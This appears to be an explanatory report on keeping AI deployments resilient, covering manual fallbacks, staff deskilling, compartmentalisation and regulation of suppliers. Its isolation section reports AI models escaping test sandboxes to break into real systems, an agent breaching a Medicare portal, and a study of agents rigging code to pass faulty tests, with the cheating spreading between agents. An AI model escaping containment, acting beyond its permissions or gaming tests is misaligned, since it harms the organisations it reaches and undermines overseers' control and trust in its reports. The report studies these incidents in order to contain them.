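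A false alarm is very disruptive if it sends thousands of patients to a queue. The service could run a second batch of 200 different cases and switch only if both batches contain at least ten mistakes. False alarms would then occur about once in 49 years, but the chance of catching a 6% error rate on the first day would fall from 77% to 59%. A less disruptive compromise might be for nurses to check the tool's riskiest advice, such as telling a patient to stay at home, while somebody investigates the first alarm.

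Testing the tool on old cases can reveal a change in the model, but not a change in the patients. If a new illness spreads, the tool may still answer last year's cases correctly while misjudging today's. Shelby recommends watching for drift, a change in the data that reaches the model. A sudden rise in the share of elderly callers, for example, is a reason to check the tool's advice, though it doesn't prove the advice is wrong. Nurses could also assess a random sample of current patients before seeing the tool's advice. This can catch both kinds of change, but nurses may miss an error if they learned their own habits from the tool.

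Shelby acknowledges that this monitoring is much harder for a model that a firm rents and cannot inspect. The firm can still run a canary set, which only requires sending questions and marking the answers. It also needs a rule for switching back to the tool, or managers under pressure from a growing queue may restore it before anyone knows what went wrong.

### How many staff does the fallback need?

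Without its tool, the triage service's nurses can answer only 2,000 of its 10,000 daily queries, so it falls behind by 8,000 a day. If there are 80 nurses answering 25 queries each, the service would need 400 nurses to answer everyone.

If a fifth of the queries are urgent, that makes 2,000 a day, exactly as many as the 80 nurses can handle. The service can therefore protect the patients in most danger without hiring anyone, if it can identify them. The 12-hour limit calculated earlier was for patients who had not been sorted by urgency. With good sorting, the less urgent patients can probably wait longer.

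The number of staff to keep follows from a short formula:

Staff = queries a day × share that cannot wait ÷ queries each person can answer

Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference. The sorting has to work without the AI, so it will probably be crude. If the phone menu flags every urgent patient but also 15% of the others, the nurses have to handle 3,200 queries a day. They may also be slower without the tool, especially if they are out of practice.

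| What the fallback has to do | Queries for nurses | Answered per nurse | Nurses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 10,000 | 25 | 400 |
| Answer urgent queries, with perfect sorting | 2,000 | 25 | 80 |
| The same, with slower nurses | 2,000 | 20 | 100 |
| Answer flagged queries, with crude sorting | 3,200 | 25 | 128 |
| The same, with slower nurses | 3,200 | 20 | 160 |

A stricter menu would flag fewer people but would miss some who need help. If it missed 5% of the urgent patients, 100 a day would join a queue that nobody was reading.

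The number of nurses needed also grows with the length of the outage, because people who can wait a day may get worse in a week. Suppose 2% of those waiting become urgent each day. Even with perfect sorting, the service needs 87 nurses on the second day and about 111 by the sixth, so a staff of 80 is enough only for the first day.

If the tool came back after five days, about 38,000 patients would still be waiting. The tool and the nurses together can answer 10,000 queries a day, which only keeps up with new ones. To clear the queue, the service would have to buy extra computing capacity or bring in more nurses, and after a widespread outage the provider's other customers would want extra capacity too.

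### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

The best-known evidence on whether staff stay competent comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how the doctors did without it.

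The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI system was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The confidence interval for this six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

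The comparison was not randomized, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects published objections and notes that nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking, and that the doctors did not find significantly fewer advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind.

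The AI in the Polish study was supposed to raise detection. Yet doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had ever used it. Busier clinics or different patients could have lowered both this rate and the doctors' later rate without AI, although Budzyń and colleagues argue that the doctors' skill had declined.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

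| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The less experienced doctors appeared to do slightly better, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for differences between their patients. Some of them did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, so they were unlikely to become dependent on it.

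*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a single-center study in which half of the examination rooms had AI from 2021 to 2023. Pedersen and colleagues found no decline in detection without AI, but they note that doctors naturally improve over three years, which could hide a loss.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The doctors they studied had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors alternated between days with it and days without. The Polish arrangement is in one respect more relevant to a hospital planning for an outage, because the first day without AI matters most and an average over the following months could hide a bad start. But the Polish doctors still practiced regularly without AI, which staff who use a tool every day would not have done.

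*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. Workers' own accounts are gloomier. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) reports interviews with cancer-clinic staff who had used an AI tool to plan radiation treatment for about six months. Some said they were slower without it, and one doubted that the team could cope if the tool "goes dark for a week". Nobody had measured their performance, so the interviews are better evidence of lost confidence than of lost skill.

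### Evidence from pilots

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Automation takes over the routine work that keeps people in practice, but people must still take over when it fails, which is when the work is hardest.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after a faulty airspeed reading caused the autopilot to return control to the crew. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* recounts that investigators named a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude as a contributing cause. But a crash has many causes, and one accident can't show how much skill pilots in general have lost.

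In a study published in 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, even if they rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognizing a failed instrument.

In a 2016 study, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, kept to the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did, so a firm can't assume that its most senior people will be its best fallback.

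Casner's finding about thinking is the more worrying one for AI systems, because most of them now replace judgment rather than movement. Regulators have responded to the evidence on pilots by insisting on practice. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration has repeatedly told airlines to maintain manual flying skills, and it recommends similar training for surgeons.

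### Experiments that take the AI away

The strongest causal evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online volunteers a series of fraction problems. For the first 12, half of the volunteers had an AI assistant that had been given the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. Those who had used the assistant solved 57% of these three problems, compared with 74% for those who had never had it. The AI users also skipped more problems.

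That gap was partly an artifact, because the researchers had removed people who couldn't solve the easiest problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid removal by copying its answers. In a second experiment, which tested everyone before the AI appeared, the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% versus 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. Among those with AI, people who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. The participants chose how to use the assistant, so the hints may not explain the difference.

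A 15-minute experiment can't show that people forget what they have known for years. It may instead show that people who copied answers missed a warm-up. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a trial at Anthropic that has the same limitation. Fifty-two software engineers completed a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group scored 50% on a quiz afterwards about what they had learned, while the others scored 67%. This result matters most for a firm's newest staff, who may never learn the skill that the fallback depends on.

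Lenharo also reports a case closer to a real fallback, in which a group of accountants had relied on automated software, without AI, for more than a decade. When their firm took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ten office workers who frequently used language models went without them for four days and kept diaries. The loss disrupted their work and exposed gaps in how they carried out tasks, though ten diaries can't show how common such gaps are.

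These results make it unsafe to assume that staff who could do the work before the AI arrived still can, though they don't show how quickly skill fades. It is easy to check whether staff can still do the work.

### Two returns to manual work

Large organizations have had to work without their computers before. On March 19, 2019, ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, hit the Norwegian aluminum producer Norsk Hydro. The BBC reported that it disabled 22,000 computers at 170 sites. The company refused to pay, and its 35,000 employees turned to pen and paper. In some plants, retired workers came back to help run the machines the old way.

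A week later, most of the worst-hit division was running at 70 to 80% of its normal output, although one unit had almost stopped. The BBC put the cost at about £45 million by June. The manual fallback prevented a complete shutdown, but it depended partly on people who had learned the work before it was computerized, and a firm that waits 20 years to test its fallback may find that nobody with that experience is still available.

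Ireland's public health service shut down all its computer systems on May 14, 2021, after a similar attack. Hospitals went back to paper records and canceled many appointments. A review by the consultancy PwC found that the service needed more than four months, until September 21, to unlock all its servers and restore 99% of its applications. By late 2022, the attack had cost the service about €80 million.

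Even that recovery depended on luck, because the attackers handed over the key to unlock the files after six days. Few plans for an AI outage consider four months of working on paper. The Irish case also shows the danger of running everything on one network, since a hospital that loses its AI in such an attack may also lose its phones, patient records and list of emergency contacts.

Both totals include the cost of system repairs as well as manual work, and Norsk Hydro's also includes lost sales. An AI outage that left everything else running would probably cost much less.

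### The price of staying ready

As an AI system improves, its fallback looks more wasteful. Suppose the triage tool gets good enough to answer 9,500 of the 10,000 daily queries. Twenty nurses can answer the remaining 500. If a nurse costs £50,000 a year (an invented figure), keeping the other 60 for emergencies costs £3 million a year. On a day without the tool, those 60 nurses could advise 1,500 urgent patients. The hospital therefore pays £2,000 for each urgent patient they advise if there is one such day a year, and £20,000 if there is one every ten years.

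The nurses could work on the wards and return to triage when the tool fails, as long as they can arrive within the impact tolerance and the wards can spare them. The hospital would then pay mainly for practice, which can be far cheaper than paying nurses to wait. One triage shift a month for each of the 60 nurses adds up to 720 shifts a year, the work of a little over three full-time nurses, at a cost of about £160,000.

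If the tool is better than the nurses, practicing on real patients also means that more patients get wrong advice. At 25 patients a shift, the nurses would see 18,000 patients a year during practice. If they made mistakes one percentage point more often than the tool, 180 more patients would get wrong advice. Pilots avoid this problem by practicing emergencies in simulators, and nurses could work through old cases. They could also decide what to advise real patients and compare their answers with the tool's before replying, which would also check for silent errors.

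Not every old skill is worth maintaining. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) reports a discussion among American health leaders. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon, recalled worrying that young colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen to 20 years later, surgeons could treat many of those complications without opening the abdomen. Eric Poon of Duke Health was more concerned about which skills doctors need to keep, because "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable".

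In Chehade's example, a technology became able to fix its own complications. Better AI may likewise correct more of its own mistakes, but it can't answer patients during an outage. A hospital could reasonably let staff forget a skill they would need only if the AI made a particular kind of error, but still have them practice what they would need if it were switched off.

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) mention "reliance drills" and periodic employee tests as ways to detect overreliance on AI. They warn that people delegate work to AI because it is convenient, so compulsory practice goes against what users want and gives up some of the benefit of using AI. They also find little evidence so far on how well resilience measures work.

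No study has yet shown how often a hospital should practice. It can begin with monthly drills and record how many patients each nurse advises and how many mistakes each nurse makes. If the average falls from 25 patients a shift to 21, the 80 nurses can cover only 1,680 of the 2,000 urgent queries, and the hospital needs either more practice or 16 more nurses.

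## How far does isolating a deployment limit the damage?

Isolation limits what a deployed AI system can reach, so even a failure nobody predicted is more likely to stay local. Drills and spare nurses help a hospital recover after its AI fails, but the hospital has less to repair if the failure hasn't spread far. Long before AI, shipbuilders divided hulls with watertight walls and electricians put each part of a house on its own fuse for the same reason.

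### Five kinds of limit

Under the principle of least privilege, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described in 1975, a program or person should have only the permissions that the job requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists it first among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The insurer's claims agent, for example, has to read claims and make payments, but it doesn't have to change customers' bank details. If the insurer withholds that permission, a bug, a hijacking or a misread instruction can't cause the agent to misuse it. The agent can still pay the wrong claims, since paying claims is its job. The insurer gives up some convenience, because an employee has to update the bank details whenever a customer changes banks.

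Separate accounts and networks keep a failure from spreading between groups of users. The insurer could run one copy of the agent for each region, with its own password and database. A thief who takes over the northern copy then reaches only northern customers. But if every copy uses the same model and that model misreads a certain kind of claim, all the copies make wrong payments at once, even though no failure has spread between them. The insurer also has more copies to maintain, and no copy can detect a fraudster who files the same claim in two regions.

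Spending and rate limits cap what an agent can do in a given time. The most it can spend is the limit multiplied by the time until someone stops it. With a limit of £5,000 an hour, a hijacking that starts on Friday evening and is discovered 60 hours later costs at most £300,000. If nobody notices for eight weeks, it could cost £6.7 million. An agent that stays within these limits can still do other kinds of damage, such as leaking an entire customer file in a single message. After a storm, the same spending limit would delay payments to thousands of honest customers, so someone needs the authority to raise it.

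In a staged release, a small share of users gets a new version first. This helps against faults in a shared model, which separate copies can't contain. If the triage service gives an update to 1% of its 10,000 daily patients, and the update harms 5% of those who use it, it harms about five people on the first day instead of 500. The method works best when harm is common and appears quickly. If the update harms only one patient in 1,000, there is about a 10% chance that it harms anyone in the first 100. Keeping the group at 100 patients a day for 30 days raises that chance to 95%, but somebody still has to recognize the harm, and all the other patients wait a month for any improvement.

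Delaying an update can be dangerous when the update is itself a defense. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike then promised to release such updates in stages. But these updates help customers detect new kinds of attack, so those who receive them last stay unprotected for longer.

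Automatic stops suspend a system when a measurement crosses a threshold. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and end trading for the day if it falls 20%. The rule doesn't depend on why prices are falling, so it suits unknown failures. A hospital could suspend its triage tool if the share of patients told to stay at home suddenly doubled. The stop would not trigger if a fault caused the tool to give that advice to the wrong patients without changing the share.

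A badly chosen threshold can itself cause problems. In January 2016, China introduced a stock market circuit breaker that ended trading for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market on two of its first four days, and regulators withdrew it. One explanation is that investors hurried to sell while they still could.

A stop may also be much broader than the failure. In March 2026, staff at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, accidentally activated dormant malicious code. It ran for 23 minutes and deleted pages on Meta-Wiki, a site where Wikimedia's volunteers coordinate. VPNCentral's *Wikipedia briefly locked editing after malicious JavaScript worm vandalized Meta-Wiki* reports that the foundation blocked editing across its projects for about two hours and disabled users' own scripts for most of the day. A commenter on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's bug tracker, asked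 for the script ban to be limited to Meta-Wiki. That would have been less disruptive, but engineers can't easily tell how small a stop would be enough until they know what went wrong.

### Twenty compartments

Suppose an AI agent manages 1,000 customer accounts, and the company divides them into 20 compartments of 50. A failure ruins every account it reaches. It usually stays in one compartment, but 5% of the time the boundary fails and the company loses all 1,000. The figures are invented. The expected loss from one failure is:

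(0.95 × 50) + (0.05 × 1,000) = 47.5 + 50 = 97.5

Without compartments, the company would lose 1,000 accounts in every incident, so the boundaries remove about 90% of the expected loss. Just over half of the remaining expected loss comes from the rare incidents in which the boundary fails. The company may not learn this from experience, because there is a 60% chance that none of its first ten incidents will spread beyond one compartment.

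| Arrangement | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 compartments, boundary fails 5% of the time | 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 1,000 | 97.5 |
| 40 compartments, same boundary | 0.95 × 25 + 0.05 × 1,000 | 73.8 |
| 20 compartments, boundary fails 2.5% of the time | 0.975 × 50 + 0.025 × 1,000 | 73.8 |
| 1,000 compartments, boundary fails 5% of the time | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1,000 | 51.0 |
| 40 compartments, boundary fails 7.5% of the time | 0.925 × 25 + 0.075 × 1,000 | 98.1 |

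Doubling the number of compartments here reduces the expected loss exactly as much as halving the chance of a boundary failure. Dividing the accounts further helps less and less. Even with one account per compartment, the expected loss stays above 50 unless the boundary improves. More compartments also mean more settings to get wrong. If moving to 40 compartments raised the chance of a boundary failure from 5% to 7.5%, the company would have gained nothing.

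The company should therefore spend some of its budget on testing boundaries. A boundary that fails at random 5% of the time will still pass 20 tests in a row 36% of the time. It must pass 59 in a row before the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%, and about 600 before the company can be equally confident that it is below 0.5%. Many boundaries don't fail at random, though. One direct attempt to use a connection will reveal whether somebody has left it open, but somebody could still open it the day after the test.

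### Agents that left their test environments

AI companies test how well their models can break into computers, normally in a closed environment with imaginary targets. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several models had left such an environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and data. Three days later, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, drew attention to the incident and identified one of the models as GPT-5.6 Sol.

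OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which a Claude model reached the internet and got into the real systems of three organizations. In the most serious case, the model obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of real data. The tests took place at an outside partner. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open without either knowing. The earliest incident was in April, but Anthropic didn't find any of the three until July. The two organizations it had managed to reach by then had not noticed the intrusions.

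Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had watched 600 ordinary runs, it would have had roughly a 97% chance of missing the problem. A direct check of whether the test machines could reach the internet would probably have found the open connection at once. The same check would not have helped OpenAI, whose environment was closed except for an unknown flaw.

A second layer of defense can help with an unknown flaw in the first. In the example of the 1,000 accounts, two independent boundaries that each fail 5% of the time would both fail only 0.25% of the time, and the expected loss would fall from 97.5 to about 52. A second layer helps less if it shares a weakness with the first. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment. The company now wants testers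 to check that the environment is closed before every evaluation, and it has added an automatic stop that blocks a model's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person.

These measures disrupted other work. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and some of its riskier training, the latter for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy during a wider effort to improve its defenses that began in April. A later review of internal tests found more configuration mistakes that models had exploited, but none had led to a break-in outside the test environment. Separation had also protected Anthropic itself in the original incidents, because the tests ran on computers with no access to its customer data or sensitive internal systems.

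Some tests are realistic enough to be useful only if the model is not fully isolated. In an incident reported on August 4, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions online after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. Testers who need that realism have to rely on close monitoring and on limits to what each run may do.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI staff also gave an agent internet access for ordinary research on medical spending. On June 19 it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12 and emailed the responsible agency on September 10, 83 days after the breach. The agency noticed the email the next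 day and confirmed the weakness on September 15.

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government found no evidence that the agent had seen personal information or gone further into the agency's network. The portal held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, so keeping patients' records elsewhere probably limited the harm more than anything OpenAI did. Officials closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems, according to *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (AsiaOne, 2026). The breach also led to a taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

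The long delay matters for every limit that depends on somebody noticing a problem. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two further incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. A rate limit of £5,000 an hour would allow a loss of almost £10 million in 83 days. Regulators are now asking about containment too. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission could open investigations of both companies in December, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

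### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly have agents work in teams, where one agent's output becomes another's input. A failure can then spread without anyone breaking into a system. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. The rules required agents that couldn't complete the task to stop and explain why. Some instead wrote code rigged to pass the faulty test, which Vaid counted as cheating.

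In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbors, and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In networks without warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

Neighbors can behave alike for reasons other than copying, but Vaid also ran experiments that changed only what agents saw. With the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, adding one accepted cheat to a team's shared record raised cheating from 44% to 96%. Cheating still spread when an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat. Of the agents who then saw one in the record, 34% cheated themselves.

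This suggests keeping rejected work out of other agents' sight, though Vaid lists that as a question for future research. Another experiment offers some support for limiting what passes between agents. Of agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, versus 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if the first agent had started with an empty record.

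Grouping agents without cutting the links between groups may do little to limit the damage. Cheating spread to 26% of agents in networks where linked agents mostly shared neighbors, and to 34% where links were random, but the experiment was too small to establish that difference. Isolation also blocks warnings, which travel over the same links. When honest agents warned the others about the faulty test, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12%, compared with 30% without warnings.

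The results may not apply to every system. All the networks used one model, and none of the 3,055 agents that moved on to a second problem cheated on it. Claude Opus 5.5, which Vaid tested separately, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. An operator could run a similar trial by planting a harmless mistake in one agent's work and counting how many others repeat it.

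### Closing websites before an attack

In October 2026, website operators had to decide whether to isolate their sites before they knew whether attacks would come. *Websites shut down globally after AI finds flaw* (Eadicicco and Ziady, 2026) reports that AI tools had helped researchers find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of the world's websites. PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes on October 21. Until an operator installed them, anyone who worked out how to exploit the flaws might be able to take over the site.

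The BBC, Wikimedia and others temporarily limited access to their sites. The Dutch government took several services offline, including DigiD, the login that residents use for many public services. *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) adds that Britain, Finland and France also suspended services, but many other countries seem to have taken less drastic measures. The outlet had closed its own site as a precaution and reopened it after installing the fix.

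Suppose closing a site for a day costs £200,000 and a break-in would cost £10 million. Closing is then cheaper on average if the chance of a break-in that day is above 2%. Nobody knew that chance, but operators could estimate how long the repair would take, which limited the cost of closing unnecessarily. A closure with no obvious end would have been much harder to justify, as would closing a service that other essential services need.

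By October 26, SC Media UK had reported that attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but it found no mass exploitation. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the response was an overreaction. The lack of mass attacks doesn't settle this, because many potential targets were closed or already repaired. Comparing sites that closed with similar ones that stayed open during repairs would provide better evidence.

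### How boundaries wear away

An agent is usually more useful when it can reach more systems, so staff keep finding good reasons to connect it. A triage tool saves time if it can read a patient's history and book an appointment. The 20 compartments in the example form 190 pairs. If each pair has a 1% chance of being linked in a year, the company can expect about two new links a year. Each may merge two compartments of 50 into one of 100, though no single link looks dangerous. The company can slow this process by giving every link an owner and an expiry date, so that somebody has to justify keeping it.

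People can also carry harmful software or output across the boundary of an isolated system. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant even though their control systems had no internet connection. Someone probably brought it in on a USB drive. With AI, moving the output across the boundary is often the purpose of the deployment. An engineer may ask an isolated model for code and then run that code on the company's main network with all of the engineer's permissions. If a model can return only a fraud score from 0 to 100, the score may be wrong, but it can't be run as code. Restricting outputs this tightly makes sense for routine decisions but would make a coding assistant useless.

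Isolation can make a system harder to monitor. Anthropic acknowledges that its security work before July had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. One remedy is a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction, so that records of what the system does can leave but nothing can enter through the same connection.

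Isolated systems still need repairs. During the PHP episode, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned organizations to check for equipment with PHP built in. A hospital device on a closed network might run for years without the fix, and a forgotten cable could then expose it. Staff can bring in updates by hand after checking that they come from the manufacturer. But each delivery could also carry in something harmful, so the hospital has to choose between frequent deliveries and running software with known flaws for longer.

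## Why do firms and countries take on too much exposure, and what can change that?

Fallbacks, second suppliers and closed networks all cost money, and the organization that pays for them often gets only part of the benefit. The rest goes to customers, patients and other firms that its failure would have hurt. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Externalities can give even a well-run firm a financial reason to stay more exposed than everyone else would like.

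### A fallback the firm won't buy

Suppose a payments company depends on an AI model that many other firms also use. Each year there is a 20% chance of a failure that costs the company £2 million and everyone else £8 million. A fallback costing £1 million a year would prevent all of these losses. The figures are invented.

| Whose losses count | Loss in a failure | Expected yearly saving from the fallback | Saving minus cost |
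|---|---|---|---|
| The company's | £2 million | £0.4 million | −£0.6 million |
| Everyone's, including the company's | £10 million | £2 million | +£1 million |

The company declines to buy the fallback, although it would save society twice what it costs. The company would buy it only if the yearly chance of failure were above 50%, but the purchase makes sense for society above 10%. If the true chance were between 10% and 50%, a better forecast wouldn't settle whether to buy the fallback, because the company and its customers could agree on the probability and still disagree about the purchase.

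The customers could offer to pay. If the £8 million falls evenly on 80 of them, the fallback is worth £20,000 a year to each, and £7,500 from each would be enough to persuade the company. But every customer does best if the others pay, and many won't know that the company uses the model.

Sharing a model also increases outsiders' losses. When a model failure takes down one payments company, shops can switch to a competitor, unless that competitor uses the same model. Each firm that chooses the popular model therefore leaves other firms' customers with one fewer alternative if the model fails, and it pays nothing for doing so.

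Managers may care even less about failures than the company's accounts suggest they should. A manager who skips the fallback and leaves after three years has a 51% chance of never seeing a failure. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies already using AI. Almost a quarter used agents at least moderately, but only one in five had a mature way of governing them. Externalities may explain some of that gap, though many of the firms were probably new to agents.

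Governments have similar incentives. In a 2009 study of American elections, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on disaster preparation saved about $15 in later damage, but they found that voters rewarded spending on relief and not on preparation. Proposals to fund resilience publicly, like those in *AI as Normal Technology*, face the same problem. Governments also have little reason to count losses abroad. For example, many of the people who lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 couldn't vote in the country that ordered its withdrawal.

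### The levee effect

Protection can draw people into danger. When a government builds a levee, an embankment that holds back a river, floods become rarer and more people settle behind it. A flood that breaks the levee can then do more damage than it would have before. The geographer Gilbert White described this problem, known as the levee effect, in the United States in 1945.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, which has had a levee on only one bank since the 1960s. In a 2020 study, Ferdous and colleagues compared seven areas along the river. Where protection was stronger, population density had grown more and the death rate in the 2017 floods was higher. Other differences between the areas could explain these results, and seven areas are too few to rule that out. In a 2023 study of the United States, Ding and colleagues found that urban growth on floodplains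 sped up by about 60% after levees were built, compared with about 30% in the surrounding counties. Some of the extra growth might have happened anyway, because officials tend to build levees where they expect towns to expand.

Levees can also lead people to take fewer other precautions. US rules require flood insurance for many mortgaged homes in high-risk zones, but not for homes behind a levee that meets the federal standard. A family there may therefore be uninsured if the levee breaks.

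The triage tool could produce a similar result. With the cap of 2,000 patients a day and a 2% chance of a bad day, the tool harms an expected two people a year. Suppose a new monitor cuts that chance to 0.5%, and managers are so reassured that they lift the cap to 10,000. The expected harm is now:

0.005 × 10,000 × 0.05 = 2.5

On a bad day, the tool would harm 500 people instead of 100, and the average number harmed is higher too. If managers had raised the cap only to 5,000, the average would have fallen to 1.25, though a bad day would still have meant 250 people harmed. The extra patients may also get faster advice, so a rise in exposure isn't always a mistake. Before managers see how reassuring the monitor is, they can at least decide how many patients may use the tool.

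A rise in AI use after a safeguard appears would not by itself show a levee effect, because better and cheaper models attract users too. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI, but we can't tell from that figure why they adopted it. A stronger test would introduce a safeguard in some hospitals before others. If the first group moved AI into more critical work than the second, or dismissed more of the staff who could do the AI's work, the safeguard would probably be the reason. Researchers would then have to check whether a failure of the safeguard did more damage than a failure would have done if the safeguard had never been introduced. They could estimate this by rehearsing an outage.

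### Supervising the suppliers

Regulators can require a fallback. British banks, for example, must be able to keep disruption to important services within set limits, called impact tolerances. But a single bank has little power to inspect or correct a supplier that serves hundreds of others, so financial regulators have begun to supervise some suppliers directly.

In the European Union they do so under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Three financial supervisory authorities decide which technology suppliers are critical. They began with the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, according to the securities authority's release *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (ESMA, 2025). The criteria include how important a supplier is to the financial system and whether its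 customers have alternatives, much like the ratings of criticality and substitutability that Shelby proposes for a single firm.

The British scheme is the Critical Third Parties regime, which Parliament created in 2023. The Treasury designates suppliers, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority oversee them together. The first four designations took effect on July 13, 2026, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Five more followed on November 17, according to Wraight (2026) in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*.

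| | EU, under DORA | UK, under the Critical Third Parties regime |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers designated by early December 2026 | 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft | 9: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 |
| Specialist AI developers among them | None | None |
| What supervisors can do | Demand information, inspect, make recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose penalties | Gather information, assess resilience, and make and enforce rules for the suppliers |

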